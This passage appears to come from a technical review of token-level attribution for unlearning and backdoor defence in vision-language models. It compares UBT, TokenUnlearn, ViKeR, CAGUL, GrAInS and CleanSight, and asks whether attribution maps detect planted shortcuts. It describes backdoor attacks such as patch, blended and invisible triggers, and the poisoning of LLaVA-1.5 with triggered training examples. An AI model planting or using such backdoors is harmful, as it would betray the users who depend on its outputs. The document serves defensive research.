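The multiplication sign means that every image is combined with every caption. With 71 pairs, there are 5,041 combinations with full captions and up to 5,041 more with shortened ones. Taking the square root for $k$ brings the number of full combinations back to about 1% of the training data. If the selection worked, every image has the trigger and every caption mentions the target, so each combination contains the association that the model should lose. The other words in a caption appear with 71 different images, so each accidental match matters less. However, if one clean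 pair is selected by mistake, its image or caption appears in 141 of the 5,041 full combinations.

The last step uses gradient ascent on the backdoored model to lower the average similarity of the pairs in $D_{\text{unlearn}}$. This objective does nothing to preserve the model's other abilities, so protecting them depends on keeping training short (five passes through the set) and on the choice of pairs and words.

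The word scores have less influence than the name "token-level unlearning" suggests, because the full captions stay in the unlearning set and the model also trains on the words that scored below 0.1. Deleting words from the second half of the set only gives the remaining words more weight. A word's score depends on the image as well as the caption, but $M(t)$ depends only on the caption, and Liu and colleagues do not specify whether UBT scores each caption again for all 71 images.

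### Differences between the published versions

The method has three versions: a March 2024 preprint, a 2024 CVPR workshop version, and a longer paper from September 2024. They differ in which words the model should unlearn.

In the March version, Liang and colleagues write that UBT works by "selectively forgetting less impactful" tokens. Taken literally, this would mean unlearning "a photo of a" and leaving "clean banana" alone. The backdoor would probably survive, and the training would target a phrase that CLIP users put in front of almost every category name. The September paper describes keeping the tokens with higher contributions for unlearning, and its examples confirm this. The two versions would be compatible if "forgetting" meant deleting the less important words from the caption before unlearning the rest, which may be what the March version intended.

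The March preprint also has $[S+1]^2$ in the overfitting loss. Minimising this would push the similarity of the suspicious pairs towards −1, although the text describes increasing that similarity. Liang and colleagues corrected the sign in the workshop version but kept the wording about less impactful tokens.

The September paper's summary of the algorithm defines the unlearning set as $D_{\text{top}}\times D_{\text{top}}$, without the shortened captions. Anyone who programs UBT from this summary will get a defence that doesn't use attribution. A successful replication would therefore provide little evidence about token scores unless the researchers specified which version they had implemented.

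### What does a threshold of 0.1 mean?

Liu and colleagues do not explain why they chose a threshold of 0.1 for words, or 0.3 in a variant that masks image patches. Their experiments vary the number of poisoned pairs and the size of the dataset (from 250,000 to 1 million pairs), but not the thresholds. They derive an upper bound on the number of pairs needed for unlearning, but consider it too loose for choosing the actual number. The March preprint doesn't mention a threshold.

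A threshold also needs a scale, and Liu and colleagues do not specify theirs. The rule of Chefer and colleagues produces scores with no fixed maximum or total. In the three-token caption example, the scores were 0.52 for "photo", 1.98 for "banana" and 1.5 for the end-of-text token. The table shows the results of applying a threshold of 0.25 to the two words' scores after different kinds of rescaling.

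| Rescaling | "Photo" | "Banana" | Words kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 1.98 | Both |
| Divide by the highest word score | 0.26 | 1.00 | Both |
| Divide by the sum of the word scores | 0.21 | 0.79 | "Banana" |
| Divide by the sum including end-of-text | 0.13 | 0.50 | "Banana" |
| Stretch so that the lowest word is 0 and the highest is 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | "Banana" |

Every row uses the same model and attribution method, but the unlearning set includes "photo" in two rows and excludes it in three. With a threshold of 0.1, the set would exclude "photo" only in the last row.

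The CLIP code in Towhee removes the start and end tokens from a caption and divides the remaining scores by their sum. If UBT does the same, the strictness of its 0.1 threshold depends heavily on caption length, because the average score would then be 1 divided by the number of tokens. For a six-word caption, the average is about 0.17, so even a word of below-average importance can pass. For a 24-word caption, the average is about 0.04, so a word must be well over twice as important as the average to pass. No more than nine words can pass, because ten scores above 0.1 would add up to more than 1.

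The same word can therefore pass in one caption and fail in another even if its original score is the same. In the example, "photo" gets 0.21 after division by the sum. If the caption had eight more words, each with an original score of 0.52, "photo" would get only 0.08.

Dividing by the highest score removes this effect of length but makes every word's score depend on the strongest word. If the original score for "banana" doubled to 3.96, the normalised score for "photo" would fall from 0.26 to 0.13. This may be useful for unlearning a single target word, because a very strong score can exclude the other words from the selection, but it could also exclude part of a target phrase of several words.

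The scale matters even more for images. If the scores of the 49 patches in ViT-B/32 add up to 1, the average is about 0.02 and at most three patches can exceed 0.3. A whole-image trigger whose influence is spread evenly would leave every patch far below the threshold. If the software instead rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1, as is common for heat maps, at least one patch always passes, even in an image with no trigger. A selected patch would then not be evidence of a backdoor.

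### Quantiles, fixed numbers and soft weights

A method can avoid choosing a scale by using only the order of the scores, which does not change when all of them are divided by the same positive number. It can then select a fixed number of tokens, called top-k selection, or a fixed share of them, using a quantile as the cut-off.

Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Unlearning What Matters*, use a quantile in TokenUnlearn, a method for text-only language models. If $\phi_i$ is the importance score of token $i$ and $r$ is the share to select, the selected set is

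$$\mathcal{S} = \{i : \phi_i \ge \operatorname{Quantile}_{1-r}(\phi)\}$$

Their default is $r=0.2$, or the top 20% of each sequence.

This top-20% rule would produce quite different selections for UBT's three example captions. Counting words as tokens, UBT kept 2 of 24, 3 of 12 and 2 of 6, whereas the rule would keep about 5, 2 and 1. In the longest caption, it might add words such as "river" or "fish" to "banana plantation", and in the shortest it would probably omit "clean". A fixed top 3 would match UBT only for the 12-word caption about the girl.

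These rules don't adapt to how many tokens matter. If one word is responsible for nearly all of the output, a quantile still selects the same share of the sequence, and the additional words may have scores close to zero. If five words matter equally and the rule allows three, tiny differences in score determine which three the method trains on. Ranking always selects something, as does stretching the scores from 0 to 1. A fixed threshold can adapt the number of tokens to the caption, but only if scores are comparable between captions.

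Wu and Zhou varied the share of tokens selected, $r$, from 10% to 60% for one model and one benchmark, and 20% gave the best balance between forgetting and keeping other knowledge. They caution that this and their other settings may need adjusting for very different data or models.

Soft weights avoid a strict division into selected and unselected tokens. In TokenUnlearn's soft version, the weight of token $i$ is

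$$\omega_i = \frac{\exp(\phi_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\phi_j/\tau)}$$

A lower temperature $\tau$ concentrates the weight on the highest scores. Since the importance scores lie between 0 and 1 and Wu and Zhou set $\tau=0.5$, one token's weight can be at most $e^2$, or about 7.4, times another's. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, one with a score of 1 and nine with a score of 0. The important token gets 45% of the weight, and the nine unimportant ones share the other 55%. Soft weighting at this temperature is therefore closer to a moderate reweighting than to a selection.

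The two versions of TokenUnlearn also differ in the total weight. With hard selection, each chosen token has a weight of 1 and the others 0, so the weights for ten tokens add up to 2. Soft weights always add up to 1, and ordinary unlearning of the whole sequence has a total of 10. The training objective is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i \omega_i\,\ell_i + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$$

where $\ell_i$ is the unlearning loss for token $i$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$ penalises changes in the model's behaviour on data that it should remember. Unless $\lambda$ changes too, a smaller total makes this penalty relatively more important. Better preservation of other knowledge may thus come partly from weaker unlearning overall, not from a better choice of tokens.

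### Methods that score the answer

UBT scores part of the model's input. TokenUnlearn scores the answer that the model should forget, which requires a different kind of evidence. Wu and Zhou hide all nouns in the question and record how much this changes the log-probability of each answer token:

$$\Delta_i = \big|\log p(y_i \mid \text{original}) - \log p(y_i \mid \text{nouns hidden})\big|$$

Suppose the question is what Anna Berg's father does for a living and the answer is "He is a florist". If hiding the nouns lowers the probability of "florist" from 0.9 to 0.01, the $\Delta_i$ of "florist" is 4.5. If the probability of "is" falls from 0.95 to 0.90, its $\Delta_i$ is 0.05. The score shows which part of the answer depends on the nouns, but not which noun that part depends on.

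TokenUnlearn combines this with the entropy $H_i$, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. It rescales both quantities to run from 0 to 1 within the sequence:

$$\phi_i = 0.7\,\bar\Delta_i + 0.3\,\bar H_i$$

A fact that the model has memorised well may have a high $\Delta_i$ and almost no entropy, giving a score of about 0.7. Wu and Zhou include entropy to catch facts that the model has memorised less well. But entropy can also be high because several wordings are equally good, so a harmless word could score up to 0.3 without depending on the question's nouns. Hiding nouns is a rule of thumb, and Wu and Zhou expect it to be less precise when a question refers to its subject indirectly or with pronouns.

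For generative vision-language models, one can change the image instead of the question. Cai, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Guided Key-Token Regularization for Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning*, do this in ViKeR, a method for removing private information about people in photographs. They replace the photograph of the person with pictures of other people, ask the same question and average the model's predictions for each position in the answer:

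$$R_i(v) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} p_{\text{full}}(v \mid I'_j, q, y_{<i})$$

Here $p_{\text{full}}$ is the model before unlearning, $I'_j$ is one of the five replacement images ViKeR uses, $q$ is the question, and $v$ is a possible token. If the answer is that the person was born in Copenhagen, the words "was born in" remain likely with any face, but the start of the city's name becomes less likely because the image no longer favors Copenhagen.

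ViKeR doesn't select tokens with a threshold. It applies gradient ascent to the whole answer and adds a penalty, with strength $\lambda$, for moving away from $R_i$. Cai and colleagues show that this changes the gradient for token $v$ at position $i$ by the factor

$$\mathbb{1}[v=y_i] - \lambda R_i(v)$$

The first part is 1 for the token in the original answer and 0 for all others. With $\lambda=0.5$, which Cai and colleagues chose for the larger of their two main unlearning tasks, a word that is almost certain with any face gets a factor of about 0.5, and one with a probability of 0.04 gets 0.98. The most important tokens in the original answer therefore get at most about twice the weight of the least important. The factor is negative for other possible tokens, so training makes them more likely in proportion to $R_i$.

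Cai and colleagues also define "normal" tokens by a probability threshold and "key" tokens by an entropy threshold, but they use these only to analyse the method, so the thresholds don't affect training. The example of Copenhagen shows why a strict division would be awkward. The model reads the name in three pieces, and only the first two are key tokens, because the last is predictable from "Copen" whatever the photograph shows.

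TokenUnlearn and ViKeR both start with answers that someone has marked for removal, and neither searches the input for a cue. If a backdoored model describes a picture as "a dog sitting next to a plane", scores like theirs could identify "plane" as the word to unlearn, but not the patch in the picture that made the model say it.

### Methods that select image tokens

Tokens can also be chosen because their scores are low. In *Cross-Modal Attention Guided Unlearning in Vision-Language Models*, Bhaila, Komanduri and colleagues (2025) want a model to withhold a person's health and criminal records but still answer questions about the same person's name or job. Both kinds of question use the same photograph, so damaging its most important parts could affect both. Their method, CAGUL, therefore changes the image tokens that receive the least attention from the question.

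For each image token $i$, CAGUL averages the attention weights from all $n_q$ question tokens over the $n_h$ heads of the last attention layer:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{1}{n_h n_q}\sum_{h=1}^{n_h}\sum_{j=1}^{n_q} A^{(h)}_{ji}$$

It then selects the $k$ tokens with the lowest averages. $k$ is 200 of 6,404 tokens (about 3%) for LLaMA-3.2-11B-Vision and 20 of 1,369 (1.5%) for Qwen-2.5-VL-7B. Unlike UBT's thresholds, $k$ was included in a sensitivity test. Bhaila and colleagues tried values from 100 to 1,000 and found similar performance throughout, with a peak at 200.

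A small network rewrites the vectors of the selected tokens before they reach the language model. Bhaila and colleagues train this network so that the model refuses private questions and answers others as usual. A separate classifier decides whether an image belongs to someone who asked to have their data removed, and CAGUL leaves all other images unchanged. The original model's weights do not change, so they still contain the private information. The selected tokens are a convenient place to add an instruction, but the model does not find or store the person's records there. A trigger patch that receives strong attention from the question would be among the last tokens that CAGUL changes.

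GrAInS, the steering method of Nguyen and colleagues, selects the $k$ tokens with the most positive integrated gradients scores and the $k$ with the most negative. Nguyen and colleagues set $k$ to 3 for text-only models and 20 for vision-language models, where image patches and words are ranked together. If an input has one very influential image region, most of the 20 may be patches, while for another input most may be words.

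GrAInS replaces all tokens in one of these groups with neutral ones and measures the change in the model's activations, the vectors inside its layers, at the last position of the input. In layer $l$, the change is

$$\delta_l^{\pm} = h_l(x) - h_l\big(x \text{ without the top-}k \text{ tokens of that sign}\big)$$

GrAInS repeats this for 50 examples and uses principal component analysis to find the main direction of change for each sign, $v_l^+$ and $v_l^-$. Their difference, $v_l = v_l^+ - v_l^-$, is the steering vector. When the model answers a new question, GrAInS adds a multiple of this vector to the activations at every position, then rescales them to their original length. It needs the token scores only to construct the vector, so it doesn't have to locate anything in the new input. It also leaves the model's weights unchanged, so switching off the steering restores the old behaviour.

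## Does token selection improve unlearning?

UBT removes most backdoors almost completely, but it does nearly as well without selecting words. Liang and colleagues tested it on four attacks, with and without word selection. BadNet adds a small patch to the image, Blended adds a faint second picture, SIG adds a faint wave pattern, and SSBA makes an invisible change that differs from image to image. The table gives clean accuracy first and attack success rate second, both in percent.

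| Attack | No defence | UBT, full captions only | UBT with word selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 62.61 / 80.92 | 61.29 / 0.01 | 61.51 / 0.00 |
| Blended | 62.58 / 97.99 | 60.81 / 0.16 | 60.56 / 0.08 |
| SIG | 62.77 / 90.90 | 62.72 / 0.25 | 62.70 / 0.27 |
| SSBA | 62.77 / 66.22 | 62.20 / 4.33 | 62.14 / 2.81 |

For BadNet, gradient ascent on full captions lowers the attack success rate by 80.91 percentage points, and word selection lowers it by another 0.01. If the test used all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, that extra 0.01 points is about five images. Under the same assumption, word selection improves the result by about 40 images for Blended and worsens it by about 10 for SIG.

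These three attacks leave almost no room for improvement, so they can't show whether word selection would help in a harder case. SSBA leaves more room, and its success rate falls by about a third, meaning the attack succeeds on roughly 760 fewer images. This is the best evidence for word selection in UBT, but it comes from a single attack.

Word selection was also supposed to protect the model's other abilities. Clean accuracy rose by 0.22 points for BadNet but fell slightly for the other three attacks. The average over all four was 61.76% without word selection and 61.73% with it.

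UBT's advantage over other defences doesn't depend on word selection either. Liu and colleagues report that attack success is 19 points lower with UBT than with CleanCLIP, Bansal and colleagues' fine-tuning defence, and clean accuracy is 2.57 points higher. These figures match the average differences over the four attacks. With full captions only, those differences would be 19.0 and about 2.6 points.

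The September paper lists 62.20% and 4.33% as the full method's results on SSBA, but the March preprint lists the same figures as the results without word selection. This could be a copying error, or the September results could come from a version without shortened captions, like the one in that paper's summary of the algorithm. The September ablation covers only BadNet and Blended, so it leaves out the attack for which word selection seemed to help most. Its BadNet figures are identical to those in March, which suggests that they come from the same runs.

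In further tests by Liu and colleagues, UBT reduced the success rate of the TrojVQA attack from 96.19% to zero. It reduced BadNet's success rate to at most 0.02% on six other image datasets and 0.1% in two image-caption matching tests. None of these tests included a version of UBT without word selection.

### Choosing the right pairs matters more

Liu and colleagues also added word selection to ABL, an older defence that unlearns suspicious training examples by gradient ascent. Their adaptation of ABL for CLIP unlearns the whole suspicious set, whereas UBT narrows the set down first.

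ABL made the backdoor stronger. For BadNet without word selection, the attack success rate rose from 80.92% to 89.63%, while clean accuracy fell from 62.61% to 51.55%. With word selection, the attack success rate was 89.56% and clean accuracy was 51.57%. For Blended, the attack success rate was 99.95% without word selection and 99.94% with it.

According to Liu and colleagues, the suspicious set contains too many clean pairs, and any poisoned pairs left out of it reinforce the backdoor during training. Selecting words by attribution solves neither problem. If a clean pair has a photograph of a dog and a caption describing it, the highest-scoring word is probably "dog", so ABL would more precisely unlearn the correct association between that word and the photograph.

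Unlike most of the UBT tests, this one left plenty of room for improvement, but word selection still made almost no difference. UBT works almost as well without word scores when the pairs are well chosen, and the scores don't help when the pairs are badly chosen. Unlearning therefore seems to depend mostly on which pairs are chosen. The size of that effect is hard to determine because ABL also used a learning rate one-tenth as high and ten passes through the data instead of five, and UBT combines every selected image with every selected caption.

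### Selecting words and image patches

Another variant of UBT, which selects image patches instead of words, did slightly worse than using no token selection. For BadNet, the attack success rate rose from 0.01% to 0.15%. For Blended, it rose from 0.16% to 0.20%, and clean accuracy fell from 60.81% to 59.90%. Compared with no selection, selecting both patches and words lowered clean accuracy for both attacks and barely changed the attack success rate.

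Liu and colleagues report that the attribution maps could find patch triggers, but suspect that errors on individual images made the selection less useful. For Blended and SIG, they argue that attribution misses whole-image triggers because it focuses on local details, and that these triggers also overlap with the normal content of the image. This explanation is plausible and fits the loss of clean accuracy for Blended, but the differences in attack success are so small that they hardly need explaining.

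Their explanation for the better results with text is less convincing. They argue that attribution can identify backdoor information more accurately in captions because it is separate from the other words. However, the scores in these captions identify the target rather than the trigger.

Attribution may be unnecessary for finding the target. If UBT has selected the right pairs, "banana" appears in every caption, so counting words would reveal it. The example captions also raise doubts about what the scores detect. Liu and colleagues write that the attacker puts the target into standard templates, but only "a photo of a clean banana" looks like one. The captions about the boy in the plantation and the girl with the fruit read like ordinary descriptions from the web. If they come from clean pairs, the scores pick out "banana" whether or not there is a backdoor.

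Knowing the target can still be enough for unlearning, because the selected images contain the trigger. The templates may also explain why selecting words adds so little. CLIP probably represents "a photo of a banana" and "banana" by similar vectors, so unlearning either should weaken much of the same association.

### Missing controls

The UBT ablation compares selecting words by score with selecting none, so it doesn't show that the scores are better than a simpler rule. Two useful controls would be deleting the same number of words at random and keeping only the target word. If either worked as well, UBT wouldn't need attribution. Neither paper reports these controls, results for other thresholds, or repeated runs.

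Word selection may also increase the amount of training. If UBT follows the formula in the September paper and adds the shortened captions to the full ones, the unlearning set doubles. Five passes in batches of 64 would then take about 790 training steps instead of 395. More gradient ascent would probably lower both the attack success rate and clean accuracy, and both fell for Blended and SSBA. A fair comparison would train on the full captions for the same number of steps.

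Other experiments by Liu and colleagues suggest how much the results vary. They ran the full method against BadNet with training sets of four sizes, and the remaining attack success rate ranged from 0.00% to 0.46%. When they varied the number of poisoned pairs, UBT reduced clean accuracy by 0.21 to 1.10 points, with no steady trend. These differences are larger than the effect of word selection on BadNet, although they don't come from repeated runs of the same experiment.

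### Does token selection help other methods?

The results for TokenUnlearn are much better. Wu and Zhou combined it with four unlearning methods on three text-only language models and tested each combination on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. They measured how readily the models reproduced the answers they should forget and the answers they should remember. Selecting the top 20% of tokens improved both scores in all 12 combinations.

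When gradient ascent was used on Llama-2-7B, selecting tokens raised the score for answers to remember from 0.418 to 0.630 and lowered the score for answers to forget from 0.163 to 0.072. Before unlearning, the scores were 0.836 and 0.812. Ordinary gradient ascent had halved the score for knowledge the model should keep, so token selection had much more damage to prevent than in UBT. On a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, selecting tokens also improved both forgetting and general knowledge in every comparison, by 0.1 to 4.8 percentage points.

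Wu and Zhou did not compare their selection with a random 20% of tokens, and their theory doesn't replace this test. Their upper bound on noise in the training signal is proportional to the number of selected tokens, so a random selection of the same size would reduce it equally. A random selection would also lose much of the useful signal, but the proof that attribution avoids this loss assumes that the selected set contains every token that matters.

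Their ablation gives some indirect evidence. When they increased the share of selected tokens to 60%, the results were about as poor as with whole-sequence unlearning. This suggests that training on fewer tokens helps, although changing the number of tokens also changes the total weight of the unlearning loss. When they varied the contribution of entropy to the token scores from 10% to 60%, the score for retained knowledge stayed between 0.65 and 0.69. The exact formula for the token scores therefore seems to matter less than the number of tokens selected.

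Soft weighting, which only moderately favours high-scoring tokens, achieved much of the same improvement. With gradient ascent on Llama-2-7B, it raised the score for answers the model should remember to 0.572 and lowered the score for answers it should forget to 0.092. Weaker unlearning might explain why the first score rose, but not why the second fell. Comparison with a random selection of tokens with the same total weight would show how much of the improvement comes from the attribution scores.

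Cai and colleagues came closer to such a control when they tested ViKeR on the vision-language model LLaVA-7B. In one variant, they replaced the predictions for pictures of other people with the model's predictions for the original picture. The model is confident about private details when given the original picture, so this variant keeps the penalty but largely stops distinguishing these details from ordinary words.

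The researchers used ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap, to compare the model's answers about people it should remember with reference answers. Averaged over three runs, the full method scored 32.4 (spread 1.4), the variant 28.2 (1.9) and plain gradient ascent 20.6 (2.9). Most of the improvement over gradient ascent came from the penalty itself, and about a third from using pictures of other people. The full method was no better at forgetting. Its accuracy on the questions to forget was 30.4%, compared with 26.7% for the variant and 25.2% for a model that had never learned the answers.

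It is also unclear whether token weights caused the improvement. In this test, $\lambda$ was 0.05, so the weights of tokens in the original answer ranged from 0.95 to 1. Such a small difference is unlikely to explain much of the improvement. The penalty also makes other possible answers more likely, which may matter more. Cai and colleagues did not test assigning the weights to random tokens.

Bhaila and colleagues tested CAGUL, which uses a trained network to rewrite the image tokens that receive the least attention, against a variant that selects tokens at random. Random selection was one of the two variants that lost the least performance. Replacing the network with random noise, or setting the selected tokens to zero, made unlearning much worse. So the network seems to matter more than which tokens it rewrites.

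This result comes from a single run and provides little evidence about selecting important tokens. CAGUL is designed to select unimportant tokens, and if most image tokens are unimportant for a given question, a random selection will also contain mostly suitable ones.

### Selecting image tokens by attention

The strongest evidence that the choice of tokens can matter comes from CleanSight, a defence for generative vision-language models. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* reports that removing image tokens with high attention stops a backdoor, while removing 90% of image tokens at random has almost no effect. CleanSight removes the tokens while the model answers a question, without unlearning.

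The researchers planted backdoors in LLaVA-1.5 by training its connecting layer on 3,000 examples, half of them poisoned. They noticed that a trigger draws attention away from the question and towards the image. CleanSight therefore computes the following ratio for each attention head $h$ in layers 10 to 12:

$$S^{l,h} = \frac{\sum_{j\in\text{image}} A^{l,h}_{qj}}{\sum_{j\in\text{question}} A^{l,h}_{qj}}$$

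Here $q$ is the position from which the model predicts the next word. CleanSight compares these ratios with those for 200 clean examples. If they are unusual, it selects every image token whose attention exceeds a threshold $\tau$ in at least one head of layer 12:

$$\Omega = \{j\in\text{image} : \max_h A^{12,h}_{qj} > \tau\}$$

CleanSight then blocks attention to these tokens in all later layers. In tests of six attacks on each of four datasets, the attacks succeeded at least 92% of the time without a defence, and CleanSight reduced this to less than 5% in every case. It also worked on other models, including four sizes of Qwen3-VL with up to 32 billion parameters.

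The table shows the control experiment, with attack success rates in percent. ISSBA is another name for SSBA.

| Attack | CleanSight | Random removal of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 0 | 100.00 |
| Blended | 0 | 100.00 |
| ISSBA | 3.14 | 98.83 |

The main results give 0 for ISSBA and 3.14 for a different attack, so the 3.14 in this comparison may be a copying error. Either way, the difference from random removal is very large. The results for Blended and ISSBA also show that attention can help stop triggers that aren't confined to a small, visible area, even though selecting image patches did not help UBT against Blended.

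However, stopping the backdoor doesn't show that CleanSight has located the trigger precisely. LLaVA-1.5 divides an image into 576 squares of 14 by 14 pixels, and the BadNet patch, 30 pixels wide, covers about nine of them. Randomly removing 90% of the tokens would delete all nine of the patch's tokens in about 39% of images ($0.9^9 \approx 0.39$). If only these tokens carried the trigger's signal, the attack success rate should have fallen to about 61%, but it stayed at 100%. Other tokens must therefore carry enough of the signal to activate the backdoor, probably because the image encoder has already mixed information between squares.

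CleanSight may also remove a large part of the image. If a head divided its attention evenly among the 576 image tokens, each would receive about 0.0017, but the main experiments use a threshold of 0.0001. The paper doesn't report how many tokens exceed this threshold. A random control that removes the same number of tokens as CleanSight would be more informative than one that always removes 90%.

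The low threshold could also explain why CleanSight still reduced the attack success rate to zero when the attacker trained the model to spread its attention evenly over the image. The researchers believe small differences in attention remained, but with even attention, the threshold might have removed most of the image.

The model can still answer questions about the image after this step, perhaps because information from the image has already reached the words by layer 12. But when CleanSight removed high-attention tokens from every image, including clean ones, accuracy on clean images fell by 9 to 14 points. CleanSight therefore relies on detecting suspicious images first.

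Another experiment did not require choosing how many tokens to remove. The researchers gradually evened out the attention from the model's output to the image tokens, leaving the trigger's pixels unchanged. When the attention was completely even, the backdoor stopped working. This supports their view that the backdoor depends on concentrated attention to certain tokens, at least when the attacker has not trained the model to avoid such concentration.

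CleanSight uses attention weights rather than attribution scores for a particular answer. It leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the backdoor works again when CleanSight is off. These experiments don't test whether unlearning would work better if it targeted the same image tokens as CleanSight.

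## Do attributions find shortcuts planted on purpose?

Unlearning tests attribution scores only indirectly, because it can succeed with wrong scores or fail with correct ones. A more direct test is to train a model to rely on a known cue, confirm that it does, and check whether the cue gets high scores. Nearly all such tests date from 2019 to 2024 and use image-only or text-only classifiers. They cover gradients, integrated gradients, relevance propagation and attention weights, but not the rule from Chefer and colleagues that UBT uses.

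Confirming that a model relies on a planted cue can be difficult. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) re-examined an earlier test in which dogs and birds always had different backgrounds. The test's designers had assumed that the model would use only the background. Zhou and colleagues found that a model trained on those images could also classify the animals without the background, so an attribution map that highlighted the bird might have been correct.

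In one experiment, researchers took photographs of two similar bird species, assigned the labels at random, and then added a mark, such as a watermark, to every image with a positive label. Only the mark predicts the label, so a model that classifies more than 95% of test images correctly must be using it.

### A hospital tag, stripes and a blurred background

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted cues in three tasks: estimating bone age from hand X-rays, grading arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognising dog breeds. The cues were a small hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes and a blurred background. Each cue appeared in the training images of only one class. In the bone-age task, that class was children before puberty.

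To measure how much a model relied on a cue, the researchers added the cue to images that the model had assigned to other classes and recorded the share that the model then assigned to the cue's class. This "spurious score" is almost the same as a backdoor's attack success rate. They called a model spurious if its score for a cue was above 0.85, and normal if its scores were below 0.1 for all three cues and every class.

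They tested plain gradients, integrated gradients and two other gradient-based methods. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image, and guided backpropagation discards negative gradients on the way back through the network. To judge the resulting heat maps, the researchers compared them in pairs:

| Measure | Maps compared | Meaning of a high value |
|---|---|---|
| Known cue (K-SSD) | Spurious model on an image with the cue; ideal map with all credit on the cue | The method finds the cue |
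| Unknown cue (CCM) | Spurious and normal models on an image without the cue | The user sees nothing unusual |
| False alarm (FAM) | Spurious and normal models on an image with the cue | The user can't tell the models apart |
| False alarm against the ideal map (FAM-GT) | Normal model on an image with the cue; ideal map | The method highlights a cue that the model doesn't rely on |

All four use the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. Each result below gives a range for plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, followed by a semicolon and the number for guided backpropagation.

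| Cue and measure | Bone age | Knee | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known cue | 0.65–0.67; 0.81 | 0.47–0.51; 0.76 | 0.71–0.79; 0.88 |
| Tag, unknown cue | 0.35–0.39; 0.75 | 0.32–0.35; 0.66 | 0.39–0.42; 0.64 |
| Tag, false alarm | 0.51–0.55; 0.68 | 0.45–0.47; 0.69 | 0.59–0.68; 0.73 |
| Tag, false alarm against the ideal map | 0.46–0.56; 0.61 | 0.41–0.48; 0.63 | 0.73–0.77; 0.81 |
| Blur, known cue | 0.19–0.21; 0.13 | 0.13–0.18; 0.31 | 0.29–0.31; 0.35 |
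| Blur, unknown cue | 0.24–0.29; 0.64 | 0.22–0.27; 0.67 | 0.33–0.38; 0.71 |
| Blur, false alarm | 0.47–0.49; 0.51 | 0.33–0.38; 0.58 | 0.47–0.56; 0.73 |

The maps highlighted the tag reasonably well when it was in the image, and the results for stripes were similar. The ideal map may be too strict a standard, since a spurious model can use the bones as well as the tag. But no method scored above 0.35 for the blurred background, even though adding the blur changed the prediction at least 85% of the time. A user looking at these maps would probably miss the shortcut.

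The unknown-cue measure is harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't alert a user who only has images without the tag. Yet for three of the four methods, maps from the spurious and normal models were only weakly similar. The tag may not have caused this difference, because maps from two normal models trained from different random starting points might differ just as much. Adebayo and colleagues don't report that comparison.

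### False alarms

The maps also highlighted the tag in models that didn't rely on it, which is the most worrying result for threshold-based selection. With plain gradients on dog breeds, the normal models' maps were closer to the ideal map than the spurious models' maps (0.76 against 0.71). With integrated gradients, the spurious models' maps were only slightly closer (0.79 against 0.77). Integrated gradients on bone age showed the widest gap (0.67 against 0.46).

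Attribution methods may highlight the tag even in a normal model for several reasons. A normal model is one whose answer rarely changes when the tag appears, but the tag may still shift its output a little, and a faithful score should reflect that. The methods also have biases. Integrated gradients favours the bright letters on a tag over dark tissue when the baseline is a black image, as it usually is in this test. Guided backpropagation can produce much the same map even when a network's later layers are randomised, so its maps may partly reflect edges in the image.

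A threshold can't correct for this because it acts on the scores from a single model. Suppose the tag's token scores 0.6 in a spurious model and 0.5 in a normal one. A threshold of 0.3, which Liu and colleagues used for UBT's image heatmaps, would select the tag in both. Unlearning would have no shortcut to remove in the normal model and could damage harmless associations. A threshold of 0.55 would separate the two models, but choosing it requires knowing how a normal model scores the tag.

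False alarms matter more when shortcuts are rare. In a hypothetical case where one model in 20 relies on a tag, and the threshold selects the tag in 90% of those models and 50% of the others, only about 9% of the selections would be correct. Adebayo and colleagues compare whole attribution maps and don't report how often the tag would pass a particular threshold.

The size of the problem is also uncertain because SSIM compares images in small windows and counts two empty windows as identical. The ideal map is empty outside the tag, so a map that is faint there can score fairly high without concentrating on the tag. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, applied the same measures to artificial heat maps. Maps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-cue measure. On the false-alarm measure, noise scored 0.996 and a perfect method scored 0.990.

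Adebayo and colleagues, by contrast, found a similarity close to zero for two images of random noise. The two teams probably scaled their images differently, since SSIM includes constants that hide differences when values are small. Comparing spurious and normal models against the same ideal map is therefore more informative than any single SSIM value. On dog breeds, that comparison showed little difference. Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, had also found that some methods were more likely than others to credit unimportant features.

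### Can people or classifiers spot an unknown cue?

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. Some saw only the model's predictions, while others also saw SmoothGrad maps, the training images that most influenced a prediction, or scores for how much the model relied on named concepts. The researchers warned only one of two groups about possible spurious cues.

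Without a warning, the median rating for spurious models was 4 with predictions alone and 3 with each type of explanation. The explanations made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the models. With a warning, the median for SmoothGrad stayed at 3. Only the concept scores lowered the median to 2, and someone must name the cue before testing for it. Ranking the training images has a similar limitation. Images with the cue ranked higher for spurious models, but a user would need to start with a test image that contains the cue and then notice what the top-ranked images have in common.

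Cardozo and colleagues argue that heat maps can contain information that people don't see. For each planted cue, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models on images of simple shapes. They trained a classifier to distinguish the two kinds using maps from 70 models of each, then tested it on maps from the remaining models. With integrated gradients, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on flat shapes and at least 98% of the time on three-dimensional ones, compared with 50% for guessing. On the three-dimensional shapes, it was almost as accurate for images that neither contained the cue nor belonged to its class.

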